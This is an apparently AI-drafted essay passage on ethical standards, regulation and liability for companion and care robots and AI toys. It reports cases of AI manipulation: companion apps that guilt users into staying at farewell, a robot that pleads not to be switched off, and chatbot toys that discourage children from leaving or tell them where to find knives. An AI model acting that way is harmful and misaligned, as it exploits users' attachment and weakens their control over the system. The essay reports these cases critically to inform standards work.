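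When a robot helps, the pretence seems defensible if the resident visibly enjoys it, if it fits what she would have wanted before her illness, and if nobody profits from her mistake. A robot seal that comforts a frightened woman can meet these conditions, but a robot that tells her it will be sad unless her family renews the subscription cannot.

### Attachment and dependence

People can be fond of a robot without harm, just as they are fond of cars and old teddy bears. Fondness becomes a problem when the robot takes the place of other people, when losing the robot would cause real distress, or when the maker exploits the bond to sell something.

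Anouk van Maris and colleagues, including Winfield, tested two of the common worries in *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020). Older adults in two British retirement villages had eight teaching sessions over four weeks with a robot that behaved either emotively or neutrally. The robot's behaviour made no detectable difference to how attached people became, and attachment stayed between low and medium throughout. This is reassuring about short, structured lessons, but a robot that lives with someone for three years has far more opportunity to become important to them. The researchers also wanted measurements other than questionnaires.

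Larger and more recent experiments have used chatbots, which have no bodies. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, then followed them for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. However, participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

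Evidence about design is more useful for writing a standard, because a maker controls the design. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies increased people's use of the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The robot in the Andersons' video used much the same tactic when it said "You don't love me anymore".

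Attachment also matters when a product stops working. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain to their children why their robot friend was about to stop talking. A company that encourages children to love a robot should at least plan for what happens if it can no longer pay for the servers.

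### Nudges, and people who obey robots

A reminder is a nudge, and it is easiest to defend when the user wants the goal herself, can see what the robot is doing and can easily refuse. If the woman asked for a reminder at eight o'clock, the first one meets all three conditions. By the fourth repetition, she can no longer refuse easily, because the robot will stop only when she swallows the pill. It would be fairer for the robot to remind her once, try again half an hour later and then stop.

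It is harder to decide whether a robot may nudge people towards goals they did not choose. *Robotic Nudges* (2016), by Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, discusses whether designers might build robots that encourage their owners to treat other people more justly. Many people would approve of that aim, but a manufacturer could use the same technique to sell more batteries. Users have some protection against both uses if they can see the goal and switch the nudge off.

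People do not always use such freedom. The standard illustration is a 2016 experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For 13 of them, it first took a wrong turn and circled in another room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make a mistake.

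The researchers then tested what would make people stop obeying the robot. In one variant, the robot pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Only two of six participants left by the way they had come in. Two tried to enter the dark room, and two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them.

The samples were small, most volunteers were students, and some may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. The robot also carried the words "Emergency Guide Robot", which made it look official. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that people will correct a robot once they have seen it fail. A maker cannot rely on the woman to notice that the robot has announced the same dose twice.

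Robots can also make it harder for users to switch them off by objecting, which leaves users with less control than an off switch appears to give. In a German experiment published in 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked volunteers to turn off a small humanoid robot after working with it. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea.

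### Toys that pass the physical tests

Children's toys show most clearly that a product can meet a physical safety standard and still behave unacceptably. In the United States, the mandatory toy standard, ASTM F963, covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, flammable materials and toxic substances. A laboratory can confirm that a toy bear's eyes are securely attached without switching on its chatbot.

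For its 2025 report, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, switched on and tested four toys. Companies market these toys for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. A plush bear called Kumma explained in detail how to light a match and, in conversations of more than ten minutes, sometimes discussed sexual topics in depth (The National, 2025). Its maker, FoloToy, later changed the bear after an internal safety audit. PIRG also found that two of the toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

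In January 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media (2026) published an assessment of three toys: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a small robot (Education Week, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). It found that 27% of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. An ordinary child would probably hear such things less often, since testers deliberately look for them. But the assessment also criticised features that work as the makers intend. Some toys are presented as companions that are always available, but free use is limited to 30 hours a month, which gives parents a reason to pay once their child is attached.

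The problem persisted after a year of publicity. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven more chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, talked explicitly about sex and revealed where a child might find dangerous objects at home. The $120 panda listed ten places in the house to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

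An inspector who asks 20 forbidden questions, each in a new conversation, could therefore pass a toy that fails after 15 minutes of conversation. Twenty questions are also too few to show that failures are rare. If a tester sees no failure in n independent replies, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. To show that a toy says something harmful in fewer than one reply in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 replies without a failure. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a child who gets 100 replies a day would hear something harmful every ten days on average. The tester would also have to start again whenever the maker changed the chatbot, which the maker can do overnight without altering the physical toy.

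Campaigners want stronger measures against AI toys. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, objects to more than the toys' bad answers. Its programme director, Rachel Franz, argues in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that they create "false trust and friendship" and displace play with other people. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that advocates called on large retailers to stop selling AI toys in November 2026. By December they were urging American states to ban them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

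The tests strongly support checking what a toy says before selling it. They give less support to the claim about friendship, because they recorded what the toys said to adult testers and did not follow any children. It is still reasonable to ask makers for evidence about friendship before millions of children use the toys.

### What the IEEE standards cover

IEEE 7014-2024 is a standard on "emulated empathy", a machine's imitation of the outward signs of understanding someone's feelings. It covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and similar states, so it applies both to a robot that reads sadness in a face and to one that displays a sad face. The standard sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using such systems. It does not prescribe how affectionate a robot may sound, so a maker still has to decide that and give reasons. IEEE has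 started a follow-up project, P7014.1, on general-purpose AI that people use as a partner or companion.

Another IEEE project, P7008, began in 2017 and deals with nudging. Its scope defines nudges as overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is wider than the usual meaning in economics, where a nudge leaves people free to choose. The wider definition is useful because it covers a robot that sulks until its user takes a pill, whether or not an economist would call that a nudge. The planned standard is meant to describe typical nudges and methods for designing them ethically. Designers cannot follow P7008 as they can IEEE 7014, because it is still a project, as the "P" indicates.

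### China's guidelines and its planned standard

China has gone further towards specific prohibitions. On 30 November 2026, its Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots must carry prominent markers identifying them as robots, and must not hide that they are not human or imitate people in ways that could cause confusion. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities must guard against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement.

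According to the Chinese-language report by 温 (2026), *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, developers of robots that interact emotionally with people or keep them company for long periods must assess the risks of attachment, dependence on the relationship and difficulty in leaving it. They must provide ways to end an interaction and to end the relationship, and must not optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, adds that they should assess the risks again after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. For the AI toys, that would mean a new assessment when the maker replaces the chatbot.

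The rule on optimisation is the most useful of these because optimisation leaves records. An inspector could read the training objectives, the results of product experiments and the targets that managers set for their staff. If the team tested two farewells and chose the one that kept people talking longer, the files would show it. A company could still optimise for something that rises with attachment, such as subscription renewals, even if attachment is not a stated target, so an inspector would have to check what each target rewards in practice.

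Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The ministry has not yet written the standard. Its notice seeks comment, from 3 to 9 December, on a plan to write one, as 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report. They list the main requirements that it would contain on contact with people:

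- The robot continually indicates that it is a robot while it is switched on.
- Makers limit "excessive emotional companionship" and do not induce users to become emotionally dependent.
- The user actively confirms any intimate physical interaction.
- One touch turns off the emotional mode.

The plan also covers personal data. Robots would need informed consent and automatic protection in private settings. Makers would have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set periods and destroy it irreversibly when they scrap a robot. Each robot would carry a unique, unalterable code so that investigators can trace an incident to the party responsible.

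According to Stan's *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (2026), the standard is aimed at humanoids in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, and is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids. Stan says the Chinese robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. The news aggregator AiSeek gives the drafting cycle as 18 months in *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), which would put the finished text in mid-2028.

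UBTech has a direct interest in the wording. In June 2026 it unveiled the U1, a series of lifelike full-size humanoids that it markets for "emotional companionship" while insisting that they are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports 13,361 pre-orders, more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. UBTech's knowledge of what such robots can do makes it a useful participant, but it also has reason to prefer a lenient definition of "excessive".

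The company says the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, a robot that reads its owner's face 100 times a day would misjudge her ten times. Such mistakes could cause the "erosion of confidence" that Menon and colleagues' workshop identified.

### Can an inspector measure "excessive" companionship?

Hours of use are easy to measure but are a poor guide to how a robot affects its user. A housebound widow who talks to a robot for three hours a day may be better off than before, while somebody who talks to it for 40 minutes may have stopped answering the telephone. A limit on hours would also fail to distinguish a robot that plays an absorbing game of chess from one that tells its user it loves them. Some AI toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, which has the effect of selling more hours.

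A rule about the robot's behaviour is easier to check than one about the user's feelings. For example, draft rules for humanlike AI from China's cyberspace regulator would require a notice at login and again every two hours (*China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*, Scientific American). A tester can check this by timing the notices. The table applies the same idea to the plan for humanoids. Its checks are suggestions, since the ministry has not yet published any test methods.

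| Planned requirement | What an inspector could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant notice of identity | The notice works in every mode, and the robot announces a human operator | Whether a confused user understands it |
| One-touch emotional off switch | One action is enough, the robot does not plead, and the mode stays off after an update | Which behaviour counts as emotional |
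| Confirmation before intimate contact | The robot never starts without it and stops when the user withdraws it | What is intimate, and who is able to agree |
| No inducement of dependence | Replies to several hundred scripted goodbyes, plus training objectives and sales targets | When ordinary warmth becomes inducement |
| Limit on excessive companionship | How often the robot starts affectionate talk or discourages contact with others | How much is too much |

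Even the simplest rows need care. A robot that announced aloud every few minutes that it was a machine would nag its user, so a permanent light or label may be better. For someone with dementia, a spoken notice could repeatedly interrupt the comfort that justified using the robot. The rule would exempt Paro because it is modelled on a seal, but not a humanoid in the same ward. The off switch for chatter must leave reminders and fall alarms working, or an older person will have to choose between safety and quiet. The user should also control the switch, so if the woman enjoys the robot's jokes, her daughter should not be able to turn them off from another city.

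"Intimate" contact needs a definition too. *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026), from the trade site Modern Robotics & A.I., found no definition in the reports it checked. A care robot that helps a woman out of the bath touches her more closely than one that hugs her. If it has to ask before every contact, she may learn to say yes without listening. If she instead agrees once for all future baths, she needs an easy way to change her mind.

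The last row of the table cannot be measured with a simple count, because "excessive" implies a comparison with what would be good for the user. The same trade site relays a report that the ministry recognises the benefits of companionship, particularly for older people, so it presumably does not aim to ban all affection. As a better test, a maker could recruit several hundred willing buyers, turn off the emotional mode for a random half of them for the first three months, and then ask both groups how often they see friends, how lonely they feel and how they would cope without the robot. If those with the mode on saw noticeably less of other people, the maker would have evidence that the design is harmful.

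Such a trial would be slow and would reveal little about any one user, who may differ from the average. It would still be better than letting each inspector decide how much affection is too much. For the reminder robot, a standard could prevent the worst of the problem without measuring affection, by forbidding the robot to comment on the woman's absence. Hearing "I missed you" when she returns gives her a reason to stay at home.

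## When does a standard bind a manufacturer, and who writes it?

A standard could forbid a robot to say "I missed you", but in most countries a manufacturer could legally ignore it. Manufacturers come under pressure to follow a voluntary standard when a legislature makes it compulsory, a regulator rewards companies for following it, or a court uses it to judge whether a product was safe enough. The European Union relies mainly on rewards, China is making some robot standards compulsory, and the United States leaves much to companies and courts.

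### How European law uses standards

Since 1985, EU laws on many products have set out "essential requirements", which state in general terms what a product must achieve. The European Commission then asks a European standards organisation, such as CEN or CENELEC, to write the technical detail. If the Commission is satisfied with the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document then becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume the product meets the essential requirements covered by the standard unless they can show otherwise.

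The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, works in this way. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A robot maker has to take four steps before selling a machine:

1. Assess the risks and determine which essential requirements apply.
2. Design the robot to meet them, with or without the help of harmonised standards.
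3. Demonstrate that it meets them, in a procedure called conformity assessment.
4. Sign a declaration that accepts legal responsibility for compliance, and attach the CE mark.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the third step alone, and the regulation lists the exceptions in an annex. For some of these, such as sensors that detect people and are sold as separate safety components, the manufacturer may still do the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Six other categories, including vehicle lifts and safety systems that learn, always require one.

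A voluntary standard can put pressure on a company in the intermediate group. The sensor maker is free to ignore the standard, but then it has to pay for an outside examination and wait for the result. Buyers can tell from the mark whether a notified body was involved, because that body's identification number follows the letters CE. If there is no number, the manufacturer vouches for its own product.

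A presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers, so meeting a standard on braking does not create a presumption that a robot meets privacy requirements. BS 8611 is not a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

Harmonised standards for the new regulation are also arriving late. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology if they want to limit their liability. The gap is widest for walking robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a trade guide that checked five ISO texts on humanoids and mobile legged robots and found that ISO had published none. A company may still sell a humanoid, since only the essential requirements are binding, but it has to make its own case that the machine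 is safe, and inspectors have no agreed standard for checking it.

### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a robot

The reminder robot may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so if the authorities treat this one as an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner, its maker has to satisfy other, mostly less specific rules. A version for care homes would come under the regulation because it isn't for domestic use, so the woman might have more legal protection from her robot in a care home than in her flat.

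The maker of a care-home robot would have to reduce the "physical and psychological stress faced by the operator" to the minimum possible. An operator is anyone who operates, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a resident who answers its reminders probably qualifies. The principles the maker must consider include avoiding a "machine-determined work rate". A robot that repeats a reminder until the resident swallows her pill also sets her pace, although the phrase suggests a production line.

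A second provision on stress, which concerns moving parts, requires makers to take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause people who share a space with it. For example, the maker of a heavy robot that often passes close behind a resident's chair would have to address the fear this could cause her, even if the robot never touched her.

These provisions cover more than older machine safety law but much less than BS 8611, because the regulation still defines hazards only as sources of injury or damage to health. "The minimum possible" stress cannot mean zero, because a robot that reminds people to take their pills could avoid causing any stress only by not reminding them. Lawmakers have left manufacturers and whoever writes the harmonised standard to decide how much stress is acceptable to get someone to take a pill.

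Where relevant, the regulation also requires a machine with evolving behaviour and varying autonomy to respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or movement, and to tell operators "what it is going to do and why". This rule calls for notice in advance, whereas the third level of IEEE 7001 lets a user ask for the reason afterwards. A light or a turn of the head may be enough before the robot crosses a corridor. One could also read the rule as requiring the robot to tell a resident before it messages her daughter, although the drafters probably had physical movements in mind.

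The strictest rules apply to safety functions that learn. If the robot detects people with a neural network that keeps adjusting to the residents, a notified body must examine that system, though not the rest of the robot. The robot may not go beyond its defined task and space of movement, and the maker must prevent it from changing its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. For example, it may learn to wait longer for a resident who walks slowly, but not to brake later because people usually step aside.

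The regulation describes these systems as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes a network that the maker trained in the factory and then froze. On a narrow reading, a frozen network no longer evolves, so the maker could assess it without outside help. That reading would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because a frozen network can fail to detect a person on the floor as easily as one that is still learning.

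Robots with evolving behaviour must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Machines must log the safety software versions uploaded after sale and keep the log for five years. These rules are a narrow legal counterpart to the ethical black box, and the second requires the kind of version record that the draft standard left optional. But the records are only for proving conformity when a national authority asks for them, so this regulation gives an injured resident no right to see them.

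The regulation requires that an interruption of the power supply not lead to a hazardous situation. This is difficult for walking robots, because a humanoid whose battery fails may collapse on somebody. The regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, such as sitting down, and if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective fully, the maker must come as close as possible. An inspector could reasonably reply that the maker could have come closer by using wheels, which are also part of the state of the art.

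### What remains of the AI Act for robots

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their makers must, for example, manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and provide for human oversight. A robot with AI could have come under both this law and the Machinery Regulation, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the overlap in July 2026.

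The Omnibus moves machinery to a part of the AI Act's first annex where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, a machine manufacturer will therefore not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Until the machinery law has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

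Lawmakers also postponed the high-risk rules for all other products, mainly because standards and guidance were late and some countries had not set up the responsible authorities. The main dates for robots are now as follows:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
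| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

From January 2027 until the new requirements take effect, a care-home robot will have to meet the existing rules on learning and record-keeping, but it will not have to meet any equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

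If the reminder robot counts as a household appliance, the AI Act's product rules still apply to it in theory. Its AI is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and product law requires an outside assessment on health or safety grounds. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody. The software that tells the robot's jokes is therefore exempt, but the software that announces doses might not be, since a mistake can put the woman in hospital. But few household devices need an outside assessment on safety grounds, so the maker would probably avoid the high-risk duties anyway.

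Emotion recognition appears on a separate list of high-risk uses, and the change for machinery does not affect it. A maker whose robot infers sadness from its user's face should expect the full duties from December 2027. Such makers would include UBTech if it sold the U1 in Europe.

The AI Act also contains bans, in force since February 2025. Companies may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The bans would presumably cover a robot that pressures a confused man into handing over his savings, but probably not one that acts hurt when he says goodbye. Oddly, the bans are not among the few articles of the amended Act that apply to high-risk AI in machinery. This may matter little in practice, because the software that keeps a robot from hitting people is usually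 separate from any software that might manipulate them.

### Who pays when a compliant robot injures someone?

Suppose the reminder robot met every standard but still announced the same dose twice, and the woman ended up in hospital. In the EU, she can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but she has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This has been the basic rule since 1985, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends it to software and makes it easier to use in cases involving complicated machines.

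A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The factors courts must consider include foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the specific needs of the intended users. A repeated announcement that a 30-year-old engineer would notice at once could therefore be a defect in a robot for people in their eighties.

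In such a case, the court presumes that the robot was defective if the woman shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the robot met every requirement, the court takes that into account but can still find a defect. The manufacturer is exempt from liability if compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect. This exemption should rarely help a company that followed a voluntary standard, because the company was free to choose a safer design. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that read the standards but overlooked published research on repeated reminders would struggle to use this defence.

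If the woman wins, the manufacturer or, more likely, its insurer pays. If a faulty sensor in the pillbox caused the error, the sensor's maker is liable too, and she can claim the full amount from either. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and dispatched the robot. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, but the woman's own fault may. The sales contract cannot take away her claim.

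If the court instead decides that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect, the manufacturer owes her nothing under the directive. She then depends on her health insurance, unless national law gives her another claim, for example against a care home that set the robot up badly.

Two changes matter particularly for robots, and the first concerns evidence. Once the woman has made her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including the robot's log. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely, although the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. Without a log, a company would find it hard to show that its robot worked properly, so it has a reason to keep one even though recording nothing would leave it with nothing to disclose.

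The second change concerns updates. Manufacturers used to be able to argue that a product was free of defects when it left the factory. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect lies in software under their control, including an update, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that replaces the chatbot in a toy bear therefore remains liable if the new chatbot talks a child into doing something dangerous.

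The directive covers little of what BS 8611 calls ethical harm. It compensates "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a girl who needs treatment after becoming addicted to a robotic dog might have a claim, but a woman has no claim if the robot only makes her miserable. A message to her daughter does not count as damage either, although data protection law may give her a separate claim.

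Each member state also has to pass its own law to implement the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until a late country passes its law, people there have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

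The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, for instance against a business that uses an AI system. It later withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes a discussion by the MEP Brando Benifei of the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. Lawmakers are divided. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green MEP who remarked that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

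### Compulsory standards in China, voluntary ones in the United States

Some national standards in China are themselves compulsory, and companies may not make, sell or import products that fail to meet them. Where such a standard applies, a Chinese manufacturer cannot choose to prove the safety of its robot in another way, as a European manufacturer can when it departs from a harmonised standard.

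The ethics standard for humanoids that China proposed in December 2026 belongs to this class, as do eight others proposed at the same time. According to Stan, the other eight cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The data-recording standard could eventually give investigators something like an ethical black box in every humanoid sold in China.

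They form part of a larger programme. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline, open for comment from 25 August to 23 September, that called for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. The standards would include methods for grading what a humanoid can do, rules for unique identifiers, ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. The industry ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models by July, so there is plenty to standardise, but a target for the number of standards can encourage committees to publish standards with little substance.

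China also has many recommended standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that six standards on subjects such as motion control and planning have been approved and take effect on 1 April 2027. The one on how robots perceive their surroundings is a recommended standard, intended partly to let buyers compare products.

In the United States, no general federal law requires a company to follow a robot safety standard before it sells a home robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. Toys are an exception because Congress made the ASTM toy standard mandatory.

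Industry associations write many of the standards. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, completed a safety series on industrial mobile robots in September 2026. The last part covers the duties of the companies that use the robots each day (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026). Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, recommends voluntary, industry-led standards for humanoids over binding rules, according to a summary by Le Fil Robotique. Her company has an obvious interest in avoiding binding rules.

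Voluntary standards still count in American courts, where an injured person's lawyer will ask why the company ignored one. But a company that follows common practice can still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though few tugs carried such radios at the time. The court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. The same could be true of robot makers that agree on an undemanding standard.

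### Who sits on the committees?

The more a standard binds, the more it matters who wrote it. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the path from law to product into five layers and names the main owner of each. Governments and international organisations own the laws. Standards organisations own the standards and the procedures for assessing them. Researchers and industry supply the testing tools, and developers and auditors run the certification. Public authorities are in charge of only the first layer, so when the law is vague, others decide what it leaves open.

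Many of those others work for companies. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies. JTC 21 is the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act. It covers AI in general, but robot makers may rely on its standards until machinery has its own. Companies also helped write the Chinese perception standard. Gasgoo names Daimon, Unitree, UBTech, Xiaomi Robotics and one national laboratory among those who worked on it.

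A committee made up mostly of company employees can still write an unbiased standard. It needs people who know how sensors fail, and those people usually work for the firms that build the sensors. Standards for bumpers and brakes also tend to serve customers as well as manufacturers, because a company gains little from a robot that injures its customers. Bias is a greater danger when the company profits from the behaviour that the standard covers. For example, researchers documented in 2001 how cigarette companies had shaped ISO's methods for measuring tar and nicotine. Smokers often cover the ventilation holes in a filter with their fingers, but the testing machines did not, so the official figures were lower than what many people inhaled. Standards for emotionally engaging robots could carry a similar risk, because manufacturers could profit from that engagement.

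Other people stay away because taking part requires too much time and money. If a standard takes three years and an expert spends 20 days a year on it, that is 60 working days plus travel. A robot company can treat this as an investment, but a charity for older people would have to take the time from its other work. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standardisation. These organisations can comment on drafts, but the national standards bodies vote on them.

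### The price of reading a standard

People who never join a standards committee may still want to check what it decided. Standards bodies finance much of their work by selling documents, and an ISO robot safety standard costs very roughly 200 Swiss francs. That is a minor expense for a manufacturer that needs half a dozen of them, but a daughter who wants to know what her mother's robot has to do after detecting a person will probably not pay it. IEEE has made several of its ethics standards, including IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001, free to read, which shows that the work can be funded in other ways.

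Unlike harmonised standards, which for a long time had no free official copy, laws are free for the public to read. DIN Media, a German standards publisher, lists the 41-page Digital Omnibus in its shop for 138.10 euros (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), but anyone can download the same text free from the EU.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this. They asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It had held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It now reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and whether a product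 meets it, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

The ruling dealt only with requests for harmonised standards that the Commission holds. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to publish all of them online, and BS 8611 and most of ISO's catalogue are unaffected. Standards bodies still have reason to worry about losing income from sales. They may then have to charge more for membership, which would make it even harder for charities to take part.

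### Should private bodies settle moral questions?

Free access to standards would let the public read them but not decide what they require. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members adopted the Digital Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Voters who dislike that result can replace members at the next election, but they cannot replace the experts who decide how many reminders an hour count as stressful.

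Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection to the EU's draft AI Act in 2021. They argued that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, although the standards bodies had little experience of fundamental rights. The objection is especially strong for companion robots. Engineers, whether alone or in a committee, have no special authority on whether an old woman's privacy outweighs her daughter's peace of mind.

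Public authorities keep some control. The Commission decides which standards to request and assesses each one before citing it. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. But officials who lack the expertise to write a standard may also find it hard to judge one. Lawmakers also depend on the standards committees. An elected parliament postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the committees' documents were late.

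To avoid this problem, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed "ethical disclosure by default" in a 2024 article on standardisation under the AI Act. The standard would specify tests, documentation and public reporting, but not how fair or transparent a system has to be. The people affected and those accountable to them would then have the information to decide that.

For the reminder robot, such a standard might require the maker to publish how often the robot repeats a reminder, whom it messages when a resident refuses a dose, how it responds when someone says goodbye and how often its sensors miss a person on the floor. Engineers are well qualified to define these measurements. A care home could then reject a robot that reminds residents ten times, and a legislature could use the same figures to set a limit, so the committee would not have to decide what respect for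 an older person requires.

Disclosure is an attractive proposal, but the committee would still make moral choices when it decided what to measure, and a company would rather publish a robot's accuracy than its attempts to keep users talking. Disclosure also helps the person who reads it, who is often not the person who lives with the robot. A user's daughter, for example, may buy the robot because she sees "reports refused doses" on the box.

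Some protection therefore has to hold whatever the buyer prefers. It would be better for parliaments to set those minimum rules, such as a ban on reporting a competent adult's refusals without her consent, and for committees to work out how to test them. Above the minimum, disclosure lets people choose between a chatty robot and a silent one. This works only if legislators are willing to answer the moral question themselves, because a law that says only "the minimum possible" leaves that question to the committee.

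## Should the robot itself reason about ethics?

Legislators and standards committees have to answer moral questions before a robot enters anyone's home. Some researchers would let the robot answer some of these questions itself by weighing moral considerations as situations arise. A standard for such a robot would have to cover how it makes decisions as well as what it may do.

### Moor's four types

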